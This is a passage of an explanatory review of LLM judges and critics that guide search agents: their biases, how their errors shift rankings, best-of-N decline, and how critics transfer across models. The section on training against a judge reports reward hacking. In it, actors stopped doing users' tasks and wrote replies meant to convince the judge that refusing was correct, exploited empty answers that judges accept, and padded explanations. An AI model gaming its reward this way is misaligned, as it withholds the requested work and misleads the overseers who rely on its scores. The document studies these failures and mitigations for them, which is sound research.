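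The judge favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so its average preference for the first position was only 7 points. The average bias can therefore be small even when many verdicts depend on the order.

KC recommends judging each pair in both orders but doesn't measure the effect. The effect can be calculated from its results if the judge never declared a tie. In English, the judge never preferred the damaged answer in both orders, so keeping only the consistent verdicts would have removed every error but left 37% of pairs without a verdict. In Swahili, it would have cut the error rate from 34% to 17% and left 52% of pairs without a verdict. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language and the damage was often obvious.

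To test whether the judge prefers longer answers, KC padded answers with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. *BabelJudge* also defines a version of this test for agents, with useless repeated steps, but reports results only for written answers. A preference for longer trajectories is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. It also doesn't measure the effect of KC's suggested remedy, correcting for length in the prompt.

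The order of the candidates could easily affect a search judge, especially one that ranks several queries at once, as GPT-4o does in RAG-Gym. Shuffling the candidates would turn a consistent preference for one position into random error, which a critic can average out in training. Li, Yao and colleagues shuffled the two actions in their training data for this reason. Length bias is probably less of a problem when a judge compares short queries than when it compares whole searches.

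### Losing track of a long run

Judges on TELBench did worse as the number of spans increased, with or without DRIFT. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 phone-agent runs as successes or failures and tested whether judges agreed with the labels. They then examined 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when GPT-5-mini was the judge. The most common cause, in 12 of these runs, was that the judge relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier.

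Showing the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. For the same total number of pixels, 12 sharper screenshots did about as well as 48, but 192 blurry ones did 3 to 4 points worse.

Shang and colleagues' method instead divides the run into groups of actions with the same subgoal and judges each action in the context of its group. It then rates each group's contribution to the task and revises those ratings in light of all the groups. On CUARewardBench, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 67.3% or 70.8%, depending on the prompt, to 81.2%. The method also calls the judge more often and writes a description of what each group should achieve, so grouping may account for only part of the gain.

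A search divides naturally the same way, with one group of queries for the earl's father and another for the father's mother. But the method has been tested only on computer use, and it relies on later actions to determine whether an earlier one was useful. It could label completed searches for training, but when an agent is choosing its next query, those later actions haven't happened yet.

### How judge errors change agent rankings

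Developers also use judges to compare agents, and the kind of error a judge makes affects these comparisons as well as the number of errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. In a ranking of 24 pairs of an agent and a benchmark, changing the judge moved a pair by up to 13 places.

A judge can make many mistakes without changing the order. If an agent's true success rate is s, the rate that the judge reports is

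s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Suppose these are 90% and 80%. An agent that succeeds half of the time appears to succeed 55% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% appears to have a rate of 48%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better agent stays ahead. If the judge's true negative rate falls to 60% on the weaker agent's runs, perhaps because its failures look more like successes, that agent's apparent rate rises to 60% and it takes the lead.

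Chance can also affect an entry's success rate. Each entry had only about 39 runs on average, so three wrong verdicts in the same direction would change the rate by almost 8 points.

Judges with a higher F1 or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) ranked the agents more like people did. Precision was unrelated to how well a judge's ranking matched the human one. A judge can have high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, but its verdicts then give little information about how agents differ on the remaining runs. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots and a simple prompt, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.97 with the human one.

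## What happens when an agent is optimised against an imperfect judge?

A test set measures a judge on candidates that someone else collected. The judge's mistakes matter more when an agent uses it to choose steps or trains on its scores. Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those that the judge overrates, and training teaches the agent to produce more of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality of the output falls. In experiments with about ten candidates per step, the harm has been small or undetectable. Training is riskier, and a judge's accuracy on a test set is a poor predictor of how reliable it will be when an agent is optimised against it.

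### Five choices in a row

In RAG-Gym, the critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings agreed with medical experts 86% of the time, and the critic trained on rollout labels agreed 71% of the time. Suppose a question takes five steps, the actor proposes one good candidate and one bad one at each step, and the critics pick the good one at these rates, with independent errors. The first critic then gets all five steps right with probability 0.86^5, or 0.47, and the second with probability 0.71^5, or 0.18.

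The model is too pessimistic about single mistakes, because a search agent can usually recover from a bad query by sending a better one. It also assumes that errors are independent, but a critic that prefers "Montgomerie family" at one step will probably prefer something similar at the next. The table relaxes both assumptions. In the last column, the agent may take eight steps and needs any five to be good.

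| Critic | All five steps right | At least five of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Right 86% of the time, independent errors | 47% | 98% |
| Right 71% of the time, independent errors | 18% | 82% |
| Always right on 72% of questions, guesses on the rest | 73% | 82% |

The critic in the last row is also right 86% of the time on average. This critic is much better than the one in the first row if the agent can't recover, because its errors fall on fewer questions. If the agent can recover, this critic is no better than the 71% critic, because the spare steps help least on the questions where the critic keeps guessing.

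### More candidates per step

Increasing the number of candidates, N, gives the actor more chances to propose a good one, but also more chances to propose a bad one that the critic overrates. If 2% of candidates are bad but overrated, the probability of getting at least one is 0.18 with ten candidates (1 − 0.98^10) and 0.33 with twenty.

Suppose an overrated candidate always wins if there is one. Another 20% of candidates are good, and the critic correctly ranks them above the remaining 78%. It then picks a good candidate with probability 0.98^N − 0.78^N, which rises and then falls:

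| N | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a good candidate | 20% | 62% | 73% | 66% | 13% |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect with two bell curves, one for the scores of right answers and one for the scores of wrong answers. At small N, the result depends on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, which is what a pairwise test measures. At large N, only the very highest scores matter, and most of them come from the group whose scores are more spread out. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the top wrong score catches up with the top right score at roughly

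N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those of wrong answers. Two invented critics show how far this can depart from pairwise accuracy:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the mean scores | 2 | 1 |
| Spread of right answers' scores | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of wrong answers' scores | 1.75 | 1.2 |
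| Pairwise accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| N* | about 35 | about 270,000 |

Critic A would do better on a test set and is the better choice for picking between two candidates, but it starts to do poorly with a few dozen. Critic B's picks would keep improving as candidates are added, far beyond any practical number. When Yano and colleagues used real reward models to score answers to mathematics and coding problems, right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

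Xiong and colleagues may have seen the start of such a decline. On MedQA, their agent's accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates per step to 71.2% with 20. They suggest that a larger set is more likely to contain a flawed action that the critic scores highly. However, the drop of 1.6 points, or about 20 questions, is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Their agent's scores generally stopped improving between 15 and 20 candidates.

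The decline is clear at much larger N. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A search agent is unlikely to sample 512 queries for one step, but in a five-step run with ten candidates per step, the critic still scores fifty candidates. If each has an independent 2% chance of being overrated, the run will contain at least one overrated candidate with probability 0.64.

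### Whole answers or single steps

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on both kinds of selection. It uses ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all tuned for judging, and eight actors of similar sizes. In reranking, the judge picks one of ten complete responses to a mathematics, coding or instruction-following task. In step-level beam search, used only for mathematics and coding, the actor writes ten candidates for the next line. The judge keeps the five it judges best, the actor continues each in two ways, and the process repeats.

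The score is normalised helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_greedy is the actor's performance when it always writes its most likely response, p_judge is its performance when the judge chooses, and p_oracle is its performance when every choice is perfect. If these are 60%, 66% and 90%, h is 6/30, or 0.2. A negative h means the actor does better without the judge.

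| Verifier | Reranking | Step-level beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B, a small judge | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The best judges chose whole responses at least as well as outcome reward models did, but they were worse at choosing steps than a process reward model (PRM) with a tenth of their parameters. None of the judges had been designed to rate unfinished work, and the PRM's lead was largest in mathematics, the subject it was trained on. Even the best verifiers achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. On two of the mathematics sets, no judge reliably beat taking the actor's most common answer.

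JETTS also shows how a standard test can understate the difference between two judges. On RewardBench, a widely used test of pairwise choices, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic is only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version, but in reranking the larger version was more than four times as helpful. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often choose by style. The candidates in JETTS all come from one actor and look much more alike, and so do the queries that a search agent proposes at one step.

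Even with a good PRM, choosing step by step may not be worth the effort. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter actor and a PRM from the same developer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight whole solutions | 72.7% |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6% |
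| Best of twenty candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Most common of eight answers | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice among eight solutions | 79.8% |

Selecting at each step, as RAG-Gym does, was slightly but significantly worse than selecting among whole solutions, and more candidates didn't help. The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern. PRM-guided search led plain repeated sampling by more than 20% with one sample, but the lead shrank as the number of samples grew, especially on harder questions.

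These results don't contradict RAG-Gym's large gains on multi-hop questions, because those gains are measured against random choice and against having no critic. But they suggest that a critic choosing among ten complete searches might do as well or better, though that would require ten times as many searches.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains mathematically why step-level selection is fragile. It calls a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. At each step, the search fails if the actor proposes no viable candidate, or if random error in the scores puts a non-viable candidate above all the viable ones. Sampling more candidates makes the first failure less likely but gives the second more chances to occur. Both failures are more likely with a weak actor,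 because it proposes fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones. The risk also compounds across steps, so a 5% risk at each of ten steps becomes a risk of about 40% overall.

That last calculation assumes that a non-viable step can't be undone, which is more realistic for a line of algebra than for a query. After a useless search for "Montgomerie family", an agent can still look up the earl's father. But it can't recover from answering too early, because that ends the run. A search critic's most harmful mistake is therefore probably to rate a wrong answer above another query.

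### How accurate does the verifier need to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this by simulating verifiers with chosen levels of accuracy. A program with access to the right answers scored each candidate, then reversed the score with a set probability. The tasks were writing database queries and solving mathematics problems with short programs. Tree search, which scores partial programs and extends the most promising, did worse than reranking complete programs when the verifier's accuracy was 80% or lower, and began to do better at about 90%. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as reranking.

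RAG-Gym's critic, with 86% agreement, falls between those two levels, but the thresholds don't carry over directly because the simulated errors were independent, the tasks were different, and tree search is more elaborate than picking one action at a time. The results with real judges are probably more useful. On both database benchmarks, even the strongest verifier did better with reranking than with tree search (70.3% against 67.5% on one, and 23.7% against 21.7% on the other). When tree search failed on a problem that reranking solved, at least half of the failures came from the verifier preferring a wrong program. In the rest, the search stopped before finding a correct one.

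### Training on a judge's scores

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on a judge's scores affects actors. It used a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. This model scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Ordinary judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating the gold standard's reasoning. The researchers then trained actors on each small judge's scores and had the gold standard score the actors' answers.

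| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Judge's score | Gold standard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, ordinary | 87.8 | Rose | Fell |
| 14B, ordinary, with written rubrics | 89.7 | Rose | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Rose | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose | Rose |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when two judges always agree. Agreement with the gold standard doesn't predict how training turns out. The ordinary judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but actors still learned to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest, yet the actors trained against it earned high scores from the gold standard.

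Those high scores were misleading. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a Llama actor trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Throughout, the actor had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote replies designed to convince a judge that not doing the task was correct. The gold standard wrongly gave these replies high scores, and so did GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter actor scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

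The reasoning judges were better at imitating the gold standard, including its weaknesses. The experiment can't show that they led to better answers, and for this actor they clearly didn't. A search agent faces a similar danger if related models both train and evaluate it. Comparing its final answers with known answers, as RAG-Gym does, would expose this kind of failure.

Which weakness an actor finds depends on the actor as well as the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied 14 types of empty or meaningless answers that judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. It defined the exposure of each type as how often the actor produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per training step, a type that the actor produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A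 type that the actor produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time earns about 2.6, so the actor should learn to exploit that one first.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the type with the highest exposure took hold first. The type that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6. Judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers were, if anything, more likely to be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

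Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, gives a reward more weight when fewer attempts in a group earn one. In a group of eight, an exploit that earns the only reward has a weight of about 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six attempts earn rewards. A search agent faces the same conditions on questions it rarely answers correctly. However, Lyu and colleagues had first tuned the actor to produce exploits occasionally. Without that tuning, it produced none within 300 training steps.

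### Damage measured against an exact standard

gpt-oss-120b could be fooled, so its scores could not reveal the full damage. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, replaced the gold-standard model with a calculation. Their actor explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

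The true reward is the F1 score of the features the explanation cites, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features determined a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

The researchers then made seven degraded verifiers, each with a different flaw. Selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The actor's true reward was 0.73 before this training. Two of the numbers in the last column come from two runs.

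| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, but ignores extra ones | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall-only | Rewards relevant features, but ignores extra ones | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Extraction noise | Misreads whether each feature is cited 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
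| Coarse taxonomy | Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Stale policy | Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a model to identify the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Training with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led the actor to pad its explanations. In one run with the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On new requests, that verifier gave the trained actor a reward of 0.94, but the true reward was 0.67. The outcome-only verifier soon gave every attempt the maximum reward, so the actor learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random noise made the reward less informative but did not create a particular exploit.

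Inaccurate scores do little harm if the ranking is right. The stale verifier scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average but still ranked them nearly correctly, and actors trained on its scores did as well as those trained on the exact reward. This supports Xiong and colleagues' decision to collect rankings instead of scores.

When the same amount of ranking error reached the actor, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them. An actor can learn to produce more of what a verifier overrates, whereas underrating mostly wastes good attempts.

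When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and settings, including a second base model, the true reward was always lower than with the exact verifier. But the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference. Their audit can therefore identify a dangerous verifier, but not predict how much it will lower the true reward.

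The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run, and the judge's task was easy. It only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program did the rest. A search judge has to decide whether a query will help, which is much harder to tell from the text.

### What reduces the damage

The simplest protection is to keep N moderate. Xiong and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 candidates. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that estimates N* from the scores as they arrive, assuming that the higher-scoring cluster of answers is correct. On problem sets where accuracy would otherwise fall, the rule raised accuracy and used fewer samples. But it never stops before 32 samples, so it would make no difference to RAG-Gym.

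Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual answers, on which a reward model is more likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then subtract from each answer's score a penalty that grows with the network's prediction error.

| Selection method | Mathematics: best N | Mathematics: N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N | BigBench-Hard: N = 512 |
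|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline in mathematics performance. On BigBench-Hard, picking the most typical answer without the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made results worse. Such a penalty might also lead a search agent to reject the unusual query that would find the page it needs.

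Joo and Klabjan instead keep several different partial solutions, because a critic that overrates one will probably overrate similar ones. Their method adds up the scores of the solutions it keeps and subtracts a penalty for similarity. Suppose two near-copies score 5.0 and 4.9, and an unrelated solution scores 4.5. With a penalty weight of 1, the near-copies total 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, while the 5.0 solution and the unrelated one total 9.5 − 1.4 = 8.1, so the method keeps the more varied pair. The method improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and was the best in 14 of 16 settings. It wouldn't work in RAG-Gym as it stands, because RAG-Gym keeps only one action per step.

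Giving the verifier more evidence can help more than changing how the agent uses its scores. Chen and colleagues ran each candidate database query and gave the verifier the result. On the harder benchmark, this raised one model's accuracy at choosing between a right and a wrong query from 49.4% to 79.6%. With reranking, the share of problems solved rose from 13.3% to 21.0%. A search agent could similarly run all ten candidate queries and give the critic the retrieved documents before it chooses, but this would require ten times as many searches.

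Several obvious remedies failed in training. Liu and colleagues found that larger ordinary judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and neither did rubrics or a penalty for moving too far from the original actor. Longer reasoning by the judge raised the gold standard's scores. The actor's tactic still worked when the gold standard's prompt was rewritten to include a warning about it. Blocking a known exploit may only lead the actor to a different one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty answer, and each time the actor learned to exploit another.

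Auditing the verifier before training is more promising. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted the next exploit in three of those four runs. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error on examples of known quality, checking whether the verifier tends to overrate, and penalising irrelevant material. The audit has to continue during training, because exploitation can't be detected from the judge's own scores. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the same record of rewards was compatible with very different trends in correctness. Checking a larger share of the possible exploits in these simulations left fewer of them in the final actor.

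Developers can also keep retraining the judge on the actor's latest output, so that it learns to recognise new exploits. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes one system that does this, WebRL. But the survey lists keeping a judge reliable under prolonged training as an unsolved problem.

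## Why might a critic trained on one model's steps work for another?

A critic only has to rank candidates correctly to pick the best one. Its scores can be far too high or too low for a new actor without changing its choices, as long as the error is about the same for every candidate. Transfer is therefore plausible but not guaranteed, because a new actor may benefit from a query that was useless to the old one, or word its queries in ways that are absent from the critic's training data.

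### Whose success does the score predict?

A critic trained on rollout labels learns to predict how likely the model that completed the rollouts is to reach a correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step gets a high label if that model corrects the mistake later. If a strong model supplies the labels, the critic may therefore approve steps that only a strong model can recover from.

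Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the critic's error for a new actor into two parts. Let r be the critic's score at some point in a solution, q_old the chance that the model behind the labels succeeds from there, and q_new the new actor's chance. Then

r − q_new = (r − q_old) + (q_old − q_new)

The first bracket is the critic's error for the old actor, which more or better training data can reduce. The second is the difference between the two actors, which would remain even if the critic predicted the old actor perfectly.

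Suppose the critic gives a score of 0.15 at a point where the old actor succeeds 10% of the time and the new one 70%. The critic's error for the new actor is 0.15 − 0.70 = −0.55. This is the sum of its error for the old actor (0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05) and the error from changing actors (0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60).

Qiao and colleagues tested a critic for questions about images, mostly in mathematics and science, to measure both its own error and the effect of changing the actor. On new problems of a familiar kind, with labels from the usual source, its errors varied but centred on zero. Its errors were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When the researchers measured success rates with a weak actor of 2 billion parameters, the critic's scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems. The bias was larger on an unfamiliar set, where the critic's own error and the change of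 actor both contribute.

### When a wrong score does no harm

The table gives invented success rates for three queries an agent might send first when searching for the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton. The critic predicts the old actor's chances perfectly.

| Query | Critic's score and old actor's chance | New actor X | New actor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "father of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
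| "Earls of Eglinton family tree" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| "Eglinton castle history" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If actor X does 0.30 better than the old actor after every query, a critic trained on the old actor will give scores that are all 0.30 too low, but it will still pick the best query. The improvement can also vary between queries, as long as their ranking stays the same.

Actor Y can read a long genealogical table, which the old actor couldn't, so it can find both the father and the grandmother in the family tree with one search. The critic still picks the query about the father, and Y's chance of success is 15 points lower than it could have been.

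For any two candidates a and b, the new actor's preference is

q_new(a) − q_new(b) = [q_old(a) − q_old(b)] + [Δ(a) − Δ(b)]

where Δ is the candidate's gain from the change of actor, q_new − q_old. For actor Y, the query about the father had an old lead of 0.30, but it gained 0.20 while the family tree gained 0.65. The new difference is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. The order flips only if the change of actor favours b by more than a's old lead, so the critic's choice is safest where one candidate was clearly better to begin with.

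A shift common to all the candidates in one state is harmless only when the agent is choosing among those candidates. If a developer had the agent reject every query that scores below 0.4, the agent would discard the family tree query when working with actor X, although X would succeed half the time after sending it. Comparing partial searches with different histories is also risky, because the shift may be larger for one history than for another.

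RAG-Gym avoids most of this problem, because its critic only ever compares candidates within one state.

### How wrong are the scores?

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how well critics' scores match the success rates of different actors. Calibrated scores match these rates, so about 70% of the steps scored 0.7 should lead to a right answer. Their main critic was a 7-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics from Alibaba's Qwen team. They tested it with six actors on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam. For each step of a solution, they had the actor generate several continuations and compared the share that succeeded with the critic's score.

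The table gives the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the two. A score of zero is perfect, and 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5. The two R1 models are Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Actor | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: Brier score, before → after recalibration | AIME: accuracy | AIME: Brier score, before → after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
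| Llama 1B | 22.6% | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 0.205 → 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.161 → 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 → 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.148 → 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 → 0.069 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.9% | 0.101 → 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 → 0.072 |

Before recalibration, overestimation accounted for at least 70% of the Brier score for every actor on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. On MATH500, the error was larger for weaker actors, as the decomposition predicts for a critic whose scores don't depend on which model will continue the solution.

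The Brier scores on AIME don't follow this pattern, which Park and colleagues describe as general. The error was smallest for Llama 1B, which almost never succeeds, and largest for R1-Qwen 7B, the most accurate actor. Perhaps the weakest actor's steps are so poor that the critic often gives them low scores, while a better actor writes plausible steps that still don't lead to a correct answer. By a different measure, which gives equal weight to each range of scores, the two Llama models still rank last on AIME.

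### Recalibrating for a new actor

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues tuned the critic separately for each actor. The actor wrote eight solutions to each of 500 training problems, then continued eight times from every step. The critic learned to predict three quantiles of the success rate (10%, 50% and 90%) instead of a single number. For quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

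β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. If the true rate is 0.4, a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.18, while a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02. Training therefore pushes the critic toward a conservative estimate that the true rate exceeds about 90% of the time.

Recalibration reduced the Brier score for every actor on both test sets, including AIME, which supplied no training problems. Simpler corrections that rescale all scores by the same rule often failed on AIME, because two steps with the same score can need different corrections.

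The main benefit was in deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, an actor with p = 0.5 needs 7 attempts, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. Park and colleagues had the critic estimate p from the problem alone. This gave the original critic no information about the actor, so it assigned all six actors the same budget, averaging about one attempt per problem on MATH500. Llama 1B got 22.8% right with one attempt and 46.2% with the recalibrated critic's average budget of 41 attempts, close to the 47.6% it reached with the maximum of 64. Qwen 7B needed only 15 attempts to reach 83.7%, compared with 85.4% for 64.

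In these runs, the recalibrated critic set the number of attempts, but the original critic still chose among them. Park and colleagues point out that a critic only has to rank solutions correctly to choose well, and their results with two different critics suggest that calibration may matter little for this. ReasonEval, another mathematics critic, was fairly well calibrated from the start. But when it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen 7B, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%. The poorly calibrated Qwen critic raised it to 86.4%.

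A developer who only wants to rank a new actor's candidates may therefore not need recalibration, which also takes a lot of computation. Solutions in this study typically had 20 or more steps, so recalibration takes roughly 640,000 continuations per actor (500 × 8 × 20 × 8). For a search agent, each continuation would also require real searches.

### Lowering every score

Qiao and colleagues tried to correct overestimation without data from the new actor. Their critic, BayesianPRM, has 20 small scoring heads on top of one language model, each with a different fixed random component so that they don't all learn the same thing. A separate network weights the heads by their estimated reliability for a given step. To favour the more pessimistic heads, the method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score. If two equally reliable heads give 0.6 and 0.7, the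 lower one gets 88% of the weight and the final score is 0.61 instead of 0.65.

The researchers trained the critic on labels from older InternVL models, a family of open-weight models that read images and text. They then tested it with a newer InternVL model and with Qwen3-VL, which comes from a different developer. The table gives accuracy for the best of 16 answers, averaged over four benchmarks.

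| Actor | Brier score: standard critic | Brier score: BayesianPRM | Accuracy: standard critic | Accuracy: BayesianPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.209 | 0.173 | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.249 | 0.221 | 52.2% | 53.1% |

The scores became more accurate for both actors, but the choices improved only slightly. In another test, Qiao and colleagues replaced the labels used to train the reliability network with success rates from the actor itself, InternVL3-8B. This lowered the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.123 but raised accuracy only from 56.5% to 56.8%, well within the variation between training runs.

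The correction also only lowers the critic's estimates. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when the critic mostly overestimates. In the earlier example, where the critic gave 0.15 to an actor with a 70% chance, favouring pessimistic heads would have increased the error.

### Labels that name no actor

A judge can apply written criteria without estimating a particular actor's chances of success. In RAG-Gym, GPT-4o ranked a Llama model's proposed queries by sufficiency, utility and non-redundancy, none of which refers to the Llama model. The ranking should be the same if another actor proposed the same queries after the same history. Judge labels therefore have an advantage over rollout labels for transfer, because changing the actor doesn't make judge labels out of date.

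However, the new actor may need something different from a search than what the criteria reward. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested whether documents that help one model answer a question also help others. The researchers collected the passages that were useful to each model and gave them to other models. The models did best with their own passages, and the sets did not transfer well. A model's own set also generally worked better than passages people had marked as useful for everyone.

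A query is only as useful as the documents it returns, and the same document can help one actor more than another. This is a serious objection to reusing a critic across models. An actor that can already name the earl's father gains little accuracy from a page that names him, and one that can't parse a genealogical table gains little from the family tree. But candidate queries can differ in usefulness much more than relevant passages do. A history of Eglinton castle is unlikely to help any actor find the earl's grandmother. Criteria-based labels should therefore transfer better when they separate useful queries from useless ones than when they separate two sources that both contain the answer.

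The criteria can also be right when success rates are misleading. If an actor can already name the earl's father, looking him up may not change its answer, but the search provides a document that supports it. A developer who wants answers backed by evidence would want the critic to score that search highly for every actor.

RAG-Gym's training data still depends on Llama in other ways. GPT-4o ranks only queries that Llama proposed, and the answer filter keeps only runs that Llama finished correctly. A stronger actor would reach histories missing from the critic's training data, and its bad queries would probably be subtler. Llama may often write a vague query like "Montgomerie family", while a stronger actor's typical mistake might be a precise query about the wrong generation. A critic trained mostly to prefer precise queries over vague ones could miss that mistake, even if all its training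 labels were correct.

### One actor's style

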